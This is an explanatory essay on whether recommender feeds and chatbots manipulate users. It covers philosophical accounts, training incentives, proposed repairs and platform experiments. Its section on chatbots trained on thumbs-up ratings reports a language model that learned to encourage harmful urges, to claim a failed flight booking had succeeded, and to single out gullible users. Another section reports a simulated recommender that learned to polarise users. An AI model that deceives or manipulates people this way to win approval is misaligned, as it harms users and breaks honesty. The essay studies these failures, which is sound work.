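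None of these definitions is easy to apply to a real feed. Carroll and colleagues report no agreement on how to measure intent or on how much of it would be enough. Some of the definitions need access to a system's model of the world, which is often buried in internal calculations that platforms rarely let outsiders examine. But leaving intent out also causes problems, because some recommenders occasionally try things at random to learn. If one of these experiments reached Alice at a vulnerable moment, the influence might be hidden, harmful and of the kind that training rewards, even though it was an accident.

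### What explains the influence?

Pepp and her colleagues want to exclude accidents without asking about anyone's state of mind. Their chapter in the same volume starts from accounts that look only at the influence. Barnhill's is one. Manipulation, for her, directly influences people's beliefs, desires or emotions so that they fall short of ideals for such states, in ways that are typically not in their interest. (She leaves open whether it must also be intentional.)

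Without a requirement of intention, this account of manipulation covers too much. Suppose Daniel is three months sober and has left a destructive relationship built on heavy drinking. At dinner with friends, he sees a stranger who looks very like his ex-partner, and he suddenly longs to get drunk. The stranger has influenced his desires for the worse but hasn't manipulated him. Similarly, if a superstitious woman mistakes a streak of mud for a crack in the pavement and anxiously steps around it, the mud hasn't manipulated her.

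Pepp and colleagues add a condition to rule out such cases. A behaviour or feature that has a certain influence on someone is manipulation only if it occurs partly because it tends to have that influence on them or on others relevantly like them. Its effect on people like Daniel doesn't explain why the stranger's face looks as it does, so the stranger isn't manipulating him. Brandon isn't manipulating Alice either, since her mood played no part in his writing to her. But Sharely's placement of the advertisement meets the condition, because Sharely put it after the photographs partly because that order gets clicks from people like Alice.

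A person can meet the condition without knowing it. Pepp and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Kate Manne, in which Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. She has no conscious wish to make them feel guilty, but she gives the presents partly because they have that effect. Brandon would become a similar case if, over several months, he fell into the habit of inviting Alice out whenever she sounded low, because that was when she said yes, and never noticed the pattern. His messages would then meet the condition, and he would seem somewhat less innocent than before.

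However, this condition is necessary but not sufficient for manipulation. Babies plausibly cry partly because crying moves adults, but this usually isn't manipulation, since a parent who hurries to the cot isn't usually falling short of any ideal. The condition has to be combined with an account of bad influence, such as Barnhill's.

Klenk makes a similar argument by appealing to a system's function. In Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), he excludes accidental influence but not YouTube's recommender, because the recommender's function of increasing engagement explains why it influences people as it does.

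Graff thinks Pepp and colleagues are moving in the right direction, but doubts we can get the explanations they need. It is often impossible to say why a deep neural network produced a particular output, and Telos shouldn't escape blame just because nobody understands its software.

This objection is partly right. We can know in general terms why Sharely's arrangement exists without tracing a single calculation, because Telos trained the network to find whatever gets clicks. But the condition depends on whether a *particular* influence helps explain the arrangement. The photographs might get clicks by making people feel left out, or by reminding them that they like concerts. The training target is the same in both cases, but only the first looks like manipulation. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to study the users, for example by showing the advertisement with and without the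 photographs and asking people how they felt and whether they later regretted buying. That is difficult, but it doesn't require decoding the network.

Pepp and colleagues don't insist that "manipulation" already means this. They also consider treating talk of manipulative machines as loose but useful, like saying that a thermometer tells us the temperature. They find it most promising to ask which concept of manipulation would serve us best. If we want to prevent bad influence, it makes more sense to look for things that keep having a bad influence because the influence works than for lookalikes and streaks of mud, which affect one person once. Regulators could do that without judging anyone's private thoughts. The algorithm would then be the manipulator, but it can't be held to account, so Pepp and colleagues put the duty to take precautions on the companies that release it.

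### Negligence instead of manipulation

Graff prefers to stay neutral on whether to call any of this manipulation. On the autonomy risk view, online influence is wrong if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain from it, unless something outweighs the wrong. The wrong is a kind of negligence. If a housing company neglects a building and it collapses on the tenants, the company has wronged them whether or not it intended the collapse.

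Brandon is again not to blame, because he couldn't have predicted any risk. Telos could have, even though it has no information about Alice's plans. Graff notes that feeds exploit moods whenever that is profitable, whereas a decent friend would do so rarely and for a good reason. Feeds may also be very good at detecting moods. A Facebook document leaked in 2017 described identifying when teenagers felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure". Facebook denied using this to target advertisements, but the ability alone is worrying in a company that makes money from clicks.

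A feed can undermine each of Graff's two conditions for autonomy in two ways, by interfering with particular choices or by weakening the abilities people use to make them.

| | Spoiling a choice | Wearing down an ability |
|---|---|---|
| Acting for real reasons | A false news story gives someone what looks like a reason to act | Heavy use harms attention and memory, which people need in order to weigh reasons |
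| Acting in line with one's own projects | An advertisement arrives in a passing mood and tempts Alice away from her French | Comparison with more popular people lowers self-esteem, which people need in order to stick to their own plans |

Disclosure can leave a person with good reasons for each choice and still not protect her projects. Suppose Sharely told Alice, "Your Sharely activity indicates an interest in spending your evenings more actively." She might think it over, agree, and go to the concert for a good reason. But if this happened every week, she still wouldn't learn French.

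Graff doesn't need to show that Alice lost any autonomy, just as we can blame a landlord for exposing tenants to asbestos without waiting to see who gets cancer. Nys and Engelen object that moods, habits and accidents influence people all the time, with or without a feed. If such influences always spoiled a choice, hardly any choice would deserve respect. Graff answers that autonomy comes in degrees, and that feeds only have to undermine it substantially more than ordinary life does.

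That answer is sensible, but it makes the question empirical. We can blame the landlord because we know that people exposed to asbestos get cancer more often than others. Graff has no comparable measurement for autonomy, offers the examples mainly as illustrations, and acknowledges that findings on self-esteem are inconclusive. The view probably works best where the evidence of risk is strongest and the platform has seen that evidence.

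Courts have begun to apply negligence to platforms, though for a harm other than manipulation. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing or operating their services, as Fortune (2026) reported. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, said that using social media as a child had addicted her and worsened her mental health problems. The jurors also had to decide whether the negligence was a substantial factor in harming her, so a risk alone wouldn't have been enough. They found that the companies had acted with malice, or highly egregious conduct, which suggests that juries have less trouble than philosophers in attributing a state of mind to a company. Both companies have appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

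### Power over a population

In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar (2021) think it is a mistake to focus on what a feed does to any one person. They accept that some of this influence is manipulative. But targeted advertising has only a small chance of changing what a given person does, and the stakes are usually low, as they were for Alice, who lost an evening and the price of two tickets.

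A feed that barely affects any one person can still have a large effect on a population. Suppose a platform arranges its feed so that each supporter of one party becomes 0.2 percentage points more likely to vote. No individual would notice, but across ten million supporters the change would add 20,000 votes, which could decide a close election. Benn and Lazar call this *stochastic manipulation*, meaning influence that probably fails with each person but still changes how the group behaves.

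They don't think the influence gravely wrongs individuals, even the few on whom it works, because an attempt with little chance of success shows less disrespect than one that is nearly certain to succeed. They assume that a failed long shot is not much less wrong than a successful one. If a successful long shot also wronged its victim as badly as a sure thing would, then everyone on whom the influence failed would have nearly as serious a complaint as the victim of a sure thing, which is hard to believe.

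The assumption about failed attempts looks shaky. Benn and Lazar themselves say that manipulation is wrong partly because of what it does to the victim's autonomy, and a failed attempt doesn't affect that autonomy. So someone whose vote changed might have a much stronger complaint than the millions whose votes didn't.

Their main point still holds, because it is about power. A few companies can reach whole populations, and only they can know how well their influence works. Even the suspicion of influence does damage, since people tend to think that others are easier to influence than they are, and it is hard to debate in good faith with fellow citizens if you think someone else is controlling them. None of this depends on what anyone at Telos intends, or even on whether Telos uses its power badly. Even if Telos only nudged everybody towards French lessons, it would have power that nobody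 had authorised.

Benn and Lazar therefore need less proof to argue that a company holds unaccountable power than to argue that a feed swung an election. It may be enough to show what the company controls and who can overrule it, whereas researchers would have to measure a feed's effect on a very large number of people to show that it swung an election. Responsibility is harder to assign, because the structure grew out of millions of uncoordinated choices to use these services. The obvious remedies also add to the problem. If platforms chose what was good for people to read, they would have even more power over them, and Benn and Lazar like the idea of giving that power to governments even less.

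### What users want to want

In *Recommended Selves*, Étienne Brown (2025) returns to the individual but focuses on authenticity, or being oneself. Brown concentrates on two parts of it: acting on desires that you endorse on reflection, and understanding who you are. Feeds tend to be bad for the first but can be surprisingly good for the second.

Endorsed desires are hard for a feed to identify because it learns mainly from behaviour, which is ambiguous. Suppose you stop on a video for twelve seconds. You may have enjoyed it, hated it but kept watching, found it eye-catching but a waste of time, or looked away because your spouse was talking to you. The software records the same twelve seconds in each case and will probably show you more videos like it. If you have a second-order desire not to want such videos, the feed works against that desire, though nobody intended it to.

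Brown's claim that feeds do this "by design" is a little strong, since platforms also collect some explicit feedback, such as X's "not interested" button. But a company could check the complaint by asking people what they would like to be shown and comparing their answers with what it shows them. A company that relies on watch time when it could ask people is responsible for that choice, whatever it intends.

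Brown's real-life example of self-understanding is Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and bisexual characters, and Spotify suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic". The philosopher Casey Doyle worries that people who let algorithms tell them about their own minds stop making up their minds for themselves. Brown replies that House didn't defer to anything, because the recommendations prompted a question that she answered herself.

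People can also draw false conclusions about themselves from a feed. Brown imagines Farah, who comes from a conservative Muslim family and thinks of herself as progressive. Her feed fills with posts for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like one, and begins to avoid her relatives. But the system may have chosen those posts only because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents. Every post might be harmless, and nobody would have intended her to draw any conclusion. She could find out that she was mistaken only if the platform told her why she was seeing the posts, and with the most complex systems, even its engineers may not know why.

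## Does training reward a recommender for changing its users, and can that be prevented?

Farah's feed changed how she saw herself, but in that story the software doesn't score better for having changed her. Some ways of training a recommender would reward it for changing users. If its score depends on what people do over several months, the system can raise it by finding items that suit them or by changing them so that they are easier to suit. The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised this worry in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Researchers have since produced the effect with simulated users and proposed several ways to stop it, none of which works in every case.

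### The route through the user

Researchers often draw the problem as a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows show what affects what. Two routes lead from a recommendation to the system's score:

- recommendation → reaction to that item → score
- recommendation → user's state → later engagement → score

The user's state means their tastes, beliefs, moods and habits. Designers want the software to use the first route. The second is available whenever recommendations affect people and the score counts what those people do afterwards. It can give the system an *incentive to influence*, meaning the system scores higher if it changes the user's state. The arrows alone don't guarantee this, because some change to the user's state must also raise the score. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system with little power over people will usually gain nothing by trying to change them.

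As with Alice's mood, the system has no direct data on the user's state. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, imagine two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One is interested in politics, and the other clicked because he saw his friends in the photographs. The system has identical records for them, but only the first is likely to click on an article about national politics. Even without data on the user's state, the system can learn which sequences of posts lead to more clicks the following week.

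A recommender can have an incentive to change its users without that incentive affecting what it does. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive *hidden* if the learning method wouldn't find it however long training ran, and *revealed* if it would. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest testing whether a system acts on its incentive to influence people by comparing what it recommends with what the same training would have produced if recommendations didn't change people's preferences. If the two ever differ, the system is exploiting its influence.

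### Two visits to Sharely

Suppose Alice will visit Sharely twice, and on each visit the software can show her one of two kinds of video. Item A is a cookery clip of the sort she already likes. Item B is an angry political video, which interests her less at first but makes her want more videos like it. The figures are invented and show her expected engagement if Sharely shows her the same kind of video on both visits.

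| | First visit | Second visit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Item B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

A system that considers only the first visit picks A, because 0.5 is more than 0.3, but one that plans for both visits picks B, which totals 1.2 to A's 1.0. B suits Alice less well than A when she arrives, and its total is higher only because it changes her.

Planning systems usually discount later engagement. If Sharely multiplies the second visit by a factor *g*, B wins when 0.3 + 0.9*g* is greater than 0.5 + 0.5*g*. This happens when *g* is above one half, so B can win even if the second visit counts for only slightly more than half as much as the first.

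One remedy is to penalize the system for changing Alice, which requires measuring the change. Without the shift, her engagement with an angry video would have been 0.3 on the second visit as well. With the shift it is 0.9, so the shift measures 0.6. If the designers multiply the shift by a weight *w* and subtract the result from the score, B scores 1.2 − 0.6*w*. A doesn't change Alice, so it still scores 1.0 and wins again once *w* is above one third.

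Suppose instead that B is a French film without subtitles, and that Alice has asked Sharely to help her learn to enjoy such films. She struggles with the first one (0.3) and loves the next (0.9). The numbers are the same as before, so the penalty that stopped Sharely from recommending the angry videos also stops it from recommending the films. No value of *w* would make Sharely treat the two cases differently, because they differ only in what Alice wanted to become, which the calculation doesn't include.

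X's feed scores each post by adding up predicted reactions to it, which makes it closer to the one-step system. But YouTube and Meta have both published work on recommenders that use *reinforcement learning*, a method that trains software by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over many steps.

### A planner that polarises people first

Kasirzadeh and Evans used a simulation to test whether a recommender trained by reinforcement learning would learn to get more clicks by changing its user. The software made 30 recommendations to one simulated person, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and got a reward for every click. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. The researchers also programmed articles from the opposing side to harden people's views, so each right-wing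 article made a left-wing user more likely to click on left-wing ones later, up to a maximum of 75%.

The software learned a three-stage routine for left-wing users. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it recommended left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed what kind of user it had. In the second quarter, it mostly recommended right-wing articles, even though the user rarely clicked on them. In the second half, it recommended left-wing articles, which the user now liked much more than before. Right-wing users got the same routine with left and right swapped. The software couldn't increase its reward by polarising the centrist user, so it recommended centrist articles. The routine also appeared with users whose profiles were absent from training.

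The researchers built in the polarising effect, drawing on studies of real social media users, so the simulation provides little evidence of how easily people polarise. It does show that the software learned to polarise users without being instructed to, and that it gave up clicks for a quarter of the session to do so.

The polarising routine also earned only about as many clicks as a crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck to whichever source had done best. That is encouraging for a company that wants to avoid manipulating people, since it might lose very little revenue. But training settled on the polarising routine each time the researchers repeated it, so a recommender may learn such a routine even when it brings little or no gain.

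### Chatbots that learn from a thumbs-up

Language models can influence people in more ways than a recommender that only reorders posts, and some companies are interested in training them on users' ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used a small Meta model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and simulated users who gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The model had already had safety training, and it behaved well in nearly all the settings before it was trained on the ratings.

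In one setting, users told the chatbot about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them. It learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training. In another, the chatbot tried to complete a task such as booking a flight, and the booking failed without the user seeing it. Admitting the error tended to get a thumbs-down, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to discourage the user from taking the trip by asking about the weather.

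The researchers then made only some of the users in the first setting susceptible. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them and gave everyone else sensible advice. It identified them from background descriptions, which the researchers had written to suggest a gullible or dependent person. Real users don't come with such descriptions, though a long chat history might give a model similar information.

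Each of these conversations had only one reply from the model, so no long-term plan was needed. The model also didn't have to change the users, because they already wanted encouragement. A third setting is closer to Alice's two visits. Its users hadn't decided whether to try something risky, such as smoking, and the researchers arranged for those who went ahead to enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users went ahead far more often. Williams and colleagues admit that this arrangement is unrealistic, but it does reward the model for changing what someone does.

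The researchers also tried to prevent the manipulation by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training and by using another model to remove bad conversations from the data. Both methods helped in some settings and backfired in others, where the model sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

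### Four repairs applied to Alice

Researchers have proposed more direct changes to what a recommender maximises. Each of the four below makes Sharely choose the cookery clip.

| Repair | What the system maximises | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Engagement over both visits | 1.0 | **1.2** |
| Short horizon | Engagement on the present visit | **0.5** | 0.3 |
| Ignoring influence | Engagement over both visits, with the second scored as if Alice hadn't changed | **1.0** | 0.6 |
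| Penalty with a weight of 0.5 | Engagement over both visits, minus half the shift | **1.0** | 0.9 |
| Influence budget of 0.5 | Engagement over both visits, among options whose total shift is at most 0.5 | **1.0** | Ruled out |

### Looking only one step ahead

The simplest fix is to give the system a short horizon, which would have prevented the polarising routine. But a system given a short horizon can still behave as if it had a long one.

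Krueger and colleagues showed this with a game in which a learner plays against its own past self. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. A learner that counts only the present round should never cooperate, and ordinary learners almost never did. The researchers then added an outer layer of training, which ran many copies of the learner at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this layer, the learners often cooperated, especially in large groups. Copies that happened to have cooperated in the previous round had higher scores when the outer layer compared them, so it duplicated them, even though no individual learner took future rounds into account.

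With the same outer layer, a simulated news recommender's predictions improved faster. Its users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of people using it shifted faster.

Something similar could easily happen at a company. Suppose Sharely runs ten versions of its feed for three months and keeps the one with the most engagement at the end. Even if each version optimizes only for the next click, choosing this way favors any version that has made its users keener. Shortening the software's planning horizon doesn't remove that incentive if managers choose between versions on long-term results.

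Krueger and colleagues tried to block the effect by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that it couldn't benefit from its own earlier influence. This mostly worked in the game but failed in the news recommender. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt repeated the recommender experiment in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). Moving the learners reduced the drift in users' interests at first but eventually increased it, apparently because it also made the system more accurate.

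A short horizon can also lead a system to cause harm that it would otherwise avoid. Suppose Alice's choices include a third item, a clickbait video that earns 0.6 now but disappoints her, so that she engages at only 0.2 on her next visit. The one-step system prefers it to the cookery clip, but the two-step system doesn't, because the clip earns 1.0 over both visits and the clickbait earns 0.8. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use clickbait to make the same point, and report that avoiding it was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. They conclude that no choice of horizon reliably removes every incentive to influence users. A longer horizon lets the system carry out and benefit from slower kinds of influence, but also lets it learn when influence backfires.

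### Leaving the influence out of the score

Farquhar and colleagues keep the long horizon and remove the benefit of changing people. Designers first mark part of the user's state as *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to say what it should be and easy to do harm by deliberately altering it. Political beliefs are an example. The system then scores each action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have under some default action:

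ordinary score = engagement(*a*, *Z*(*a*))

new score = engagement(*a*, *Z*(*d*))

Here *a* is the action the system is considering, *d* is the default, and *Z* is the delicate state that follows from each. For item B, the second visit counts as 0.3 instead of 0.9, so the system isn't rewarded for changing Alice's taste. It may still plan ahead in other ways, such as by building loyalty through good service.

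They illustrate the idea with a robot whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short route, which runs beside a river. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. The altered robot takes the long route. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the altered robot takes the short route, because it is clear.

This kind of score would not reward a feed for making Alice restless with photographs of parties. But if she arrived restless after a bad day at work, the feed would still show her the concert advertisement when she was most likely to click. The repair would therefore leave in place the incentive to take advantage of a mood, which was part of Graff's complaint.

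Removing the incentive doesn't stop the influence either. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on the simulated news recommender, where people become more interested in whatever they see. Users' interests still drifted, though more slowly than under ordinary training, and there was no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift. The method makes a system safe only if side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition *stability*, and they say that proving it is an open problem.

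The new score is also hard to calculate, because it depends on how Alice would respond on her second visit if she had watched the angry video and it hadn't changed her. No experiment can create that situation. Farquhar and colleagues show that beyond a single step, experiments can't determine such quantities without further assumptions, so designers would have to rely on a simulation of her.

### Putting a price on change

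A penalty gives the system a reason to avoid shifts, including accidental ones. The version in Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, works much like the calculation for Alice. It measures a shift by how much more engagement the chosen items get from the changed user than they would have got from an unchanged one:

penalised score = engagement − *w* × (engagement − engagement from the unchanged user)

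Their "unchanged user" has either the person's initial tastes or the tastes the person would have developed with a recommender that chose at random, which they call *natural* preferences. Their training objective adds up the engagement measured by current, initial and natural tastes, with equal weight on each.

They tested this on simulated people whose tastes were represented as directions on a circle. Everyone's tastes started near 130 degrees. People chose more predictably when their tastes were near either of two other points, so a system could get more engagement by moving them there. The table gives the average total engagement for each trained system, measured according to each set of tastes.

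| System | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system got the most engagement by a wide margin, but its recommendations had almost no value to users when judged by their original tastes, scoring −0.08. The penalty raised that score to 6.21 but cut current engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. The researchers call this loss slight, but it is almost 30%, and a company already earning money from the higher engagement would probably disagree. However, the penalised system got only about 7% less engagement than the ordinary one-step system.

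The penalty weight needed depends on how far ahead the system plans. Suppose Alice stays changed and comes back three more times instead of once. The cookery clips now earn 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.0. The angry videos earn 0.3 + 3 × 0.9 = 3.0, with a shift of 0.6 on each of the three later visits. A weight of one half was enough when the system planned for two visits, but now it reduces the angry videos' total only to 3.0 − 0.9 = 2.1, so the system still chooses them. As the planning horizon grows, the weight needed rises toward two thirds. A company that lengthened the horizon without adjusting the weight could bring the problem back.

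### Setting a limit on change

With a penalty, a profitable enough shift is still worth making. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a fixed limit instead, which no amount of engagement can buy off. Their formulas compare the person's expected preferences at time *t* under the system with those under some baseline, and call the distance between them Δ(*t*):

Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*

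Δ(*t*) ≤ *δ* at every step

*B* is the total influence budget. They describe the second limit as a cap on the speed of change, which would let someone's tastes shift gradually but not suddenly.

The formulas don't quite work as intended, because Δ(*t*) is the gap from the baseline at a given moment, not the movement since the previous one. The second formula therefore limits how far a person can be from the baseline, however slowly they got there. The first counts the same gap again at every step, so even a small permanent change eventually exceeds any fixed budget. With daily visits, a lasting change of 0.1 uses 0.1 of the budget each day, or 36.5 over a year. A budget for how much a person moves would have to add up the changes in the gap.

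Taking the expected preference also hides some large shifts. If a feed is equally likely to push a moderate user to the far left or the far right, the average outcome is still moderate, and the formula may record no influence. Measuring the distance for each possible outcome before averaging would detect these shifts.

Kanwal and Tran present the proposal as a sketch. They report no experiments and leave open how to measure distance, how large the budget should be, and what the baseline is. They suggest that requirements should grow with a system's influence, so that a tool people use briefly needs less control than one they use for years.

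### Changed compared with what?

All of these repairs except the short horizon need a *baseline*, an imagined alternative to measure a shift against. Suppose that before an election, Alice's interest in politics is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The election would raise it to 0.5 if she used no feed, and to 0.7 if she used a chronological feed full of posts from excited friends. With Sharely's feed, it rises to 0.6.

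| Baseline | Alice's interest under it | Sharely's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Alice as she was | 0.2 | +0.4 |
| No feed | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| Chronological feed | 0.7 | −0.1 |

Depending on the baseline, Sharely has made her much more political, slightly more political or slightly less.

A user's initial preferences are the easiest baseline to record, but measuring from them attributes all her growth to the system. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe a user who develops an interest in politics independently but keeps getting few political articles because the software relies on an old model of her. If someone has used feeds since childhood, earlier feeds have also partly shaped her initial preferences.

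The 2022 paper's natural preferences avoid the first problem. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would ask how someone's tastes would develop if that person could see and process everything available. In practice, they use a random recommender instead. But Farquhar and colleagues found that random selection also affects people. It also reflects whatever the platform happens to stock, so if most of a site's videos are angry, most of a random feed will be too.

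Even a perfect no-feed baseline may be the wrong one. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing educational software with a human tutor, since the software is meant to change the student. They also note that someone caught in an addiction may need a system that moves them off the path they were already on. So choosing a baseline involves a view about which changes are welcome.

### Which version of Bob should decide?

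Asking the user may not solve the problem, because the answer may depend on when you ask. A 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues gives a simple example. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and values seeing one at −100. After seeing one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and values each further one at +100. A system that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each step will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, because −100 + 100 + 100 is a net gain. A system that considers only Bob's final opinion will convert him even if it plans fewer steps ahead.

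Letting the original Bob decide protects him only if the system learns his preferences before anyone has converted him to conspiracy theories. If he is already a conspiracy theorist by then, the system will steer him to stay one, and will pull him back if he starts to have doubts. Regularly updating its record of his preferences doesn't necessarily help, because each time he may ask for more of the same.

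Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find a failure for each. The most cautious is their own proposal, which lets the system act only if every version of the person it could produce would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. But the two versions of Bob disagree about everything, so the system may do nothing for him. The researchers expect the same in many real settings.

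Alice's French films differ because she wanted the change before it happened, a second-order desire the feed could have served. The formal model handles this badly because it lets each version of Alice rate what the system shows her, but doesn't let her directly rate the move from one version to another. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation. Kanwal and Tran would check at the end whether a person endorses the whole process. The films would pass this test, but so would Bob's conversion, so they combine it with the influence budget and a rule against making people's factual beliefs less accurate. An endorsement given in advance seems better evidence, since the system hasn't yet had a chance to shape it.

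### Models of users and real users

Each of these simulations is built with an effect that rewards influencing people. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their 2022 set-up so that a planning system would act on its incentive, and that not all real settings will be like that. The results therefore support the claim that if people's preferences can move in a direction that raises the score, ordinary training can produce a recommender that moves them that way without anyone intending it. Experiments on platforms are needed to measure how far real feeds change people's preferences.

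The repairs face a similar gap, because they need an estimate of preferences that nobody can observe. The 2022 paper estimates them with a model trained on 10,000 recorded histories of what simulated people saw and chose. The model was good enough to train a penalised system that did almost as well as one trained on the simulated people directly. However, it overestimated the unpenalised system's scores. It estimated a score of 1.28 by users' initial tastes, when the true score was −0.08, and 2.05 by their natural tastes, when the true score was −1.09. It still ranked the two systems correctly, which is enough for choosing between them but would not be enough for enforcing an influence budget, where the size of the shift decides whether a system is within the limit.

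The researchers could discover this error only because they had programmed the simulated users. With real people, they could check whether the model predicts clicks. But behaviour is ambiguous, as Brown points out, so a model could predict clicks correctly while getting the reasons for them wrong.

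## What have experiments on real platforms shown?

Researchers have run quite a few experiments on how real feeds affect people, mostly on X and with American users. The results are easy to misread because a feed could change what Alice sees, what she does, or what she believes and wants, and one change need not bring the others. She might see more party photographs and ignore them all, or buy concert tickets without any lasting change in what she wants. Whether she would approve of the feed if she thought about it is a separate question.

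Normally only the platform can show a different feed to randomly chosen users. Platforms rarely cooperate with outside experiments, according to *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. Some researchers therefore pay people to change a setting, and others ask them to install a browser extension that rearranges the page before they see it. Researchers can also build new feeds on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders do this.

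### What people see

The simplest kind of study is an audit, which records what a system shows people without changing it. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) audited the feeds of 806 users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets in the engagement-ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed, then asked the user questions about all of them in a mixed order.

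The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings usually vary). If the ratings followed a bell curve, a shift of that size would move a tweet from the middle of the range to above about two thirds of the others. The ranked tweets also expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24 standard deviations. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations.

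The comparison with followed accounts matters because users' own choices can easily distort an audit. A feed full of angry posts may belong to someone who follows angry people. Milli and colleagues recount that studies of YouTube found viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although critics had widely suspected that its recommendations led viewers down "rabbit holes" to extreme videos. An automated account that clicks through recommendations can show where the software leads, but not how real people get there, because it has no interests of its own.

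Even this comparison is flawed, because people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has already shown them. The algorithm therefore partly shapes the chronological feed too, so comparing the two feeds would understate its influence.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found a similar pattern after Elon Musk bought the company. In the summer of 2023, some participants ran an extension that saved the first 100 posts they would have seen in each of X's two feeds, the algorithmic "For You" and the chronological "Following".

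| | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Average likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |
| Posts from news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |

The algorithm favoured conservative posts, but these participants still saw about twice as many liberal ones. The biggest change was that news organisations lost more than half their share. Musk's politics can't fully explain the tilt, because an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithmic feed already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016.

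Researchers could use Bluesky to test engagement ranking without interference from a platform owner's preferences. In an eight-week trial, William Brady's team randomly gave 2,000 American users one of three feeds that the team had built (Northwestern University, 2026). One ranked posts by predicted engagement, as X and Meta do, and another was chronological. The engagement feed showed roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one before the 2024 election and nearly 80% more after it, according to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research.

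In Nature's *Peer Review File*, a referee who reviewed the team's first submitted plan objects that measuring what a feed shows is close to checking that the algorithm works as designed. That is fair, but the check is still useful here because it shows that ranking by engagement is enough to produce the tilt towards outrage.

These audits bear most directly on the trickery account, on which a manipulator induces faulty beliefs or emotions. They show that engagement ranking gives people a lopsided sample of what others post, as Alice's timeline did, but not that users form false beliefs as a result. Brady's team did report that people with the engagement feed were less able to gauge social norms, which would be a mistake of this kind. But another referee of the original plan had pointed out that if a feed makes people think outrage is more acceptable, their beliefs may have become more accurate,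 or the feed may have changed what others accept. To find out, researchers would have to measure both the norm and people's beliefs about it.

### What people do

Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active X users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. Some had previously used the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one, so the experiment tested the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

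Among people who had used the chronological feed, 82% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who kept the chronological one. Those who switched also began following more accounts run by conservative political activists. Switching the algorithm off had no clear effect on how much people used X or how many of these accounts they followed.

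The feed does influence behaviour, but a platform's own ranking isn't always the one that keeps people on the site longest. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternatives to the platforms' feeds on 9,386 people who used Facebook, X and Reddit on a computer. For up to six months around the 2024 election, a browser extension altered their feeds on all three sites. Some versions moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up, and one of these also moved insults and outrage down. Others added news or replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties. On average, people spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X.

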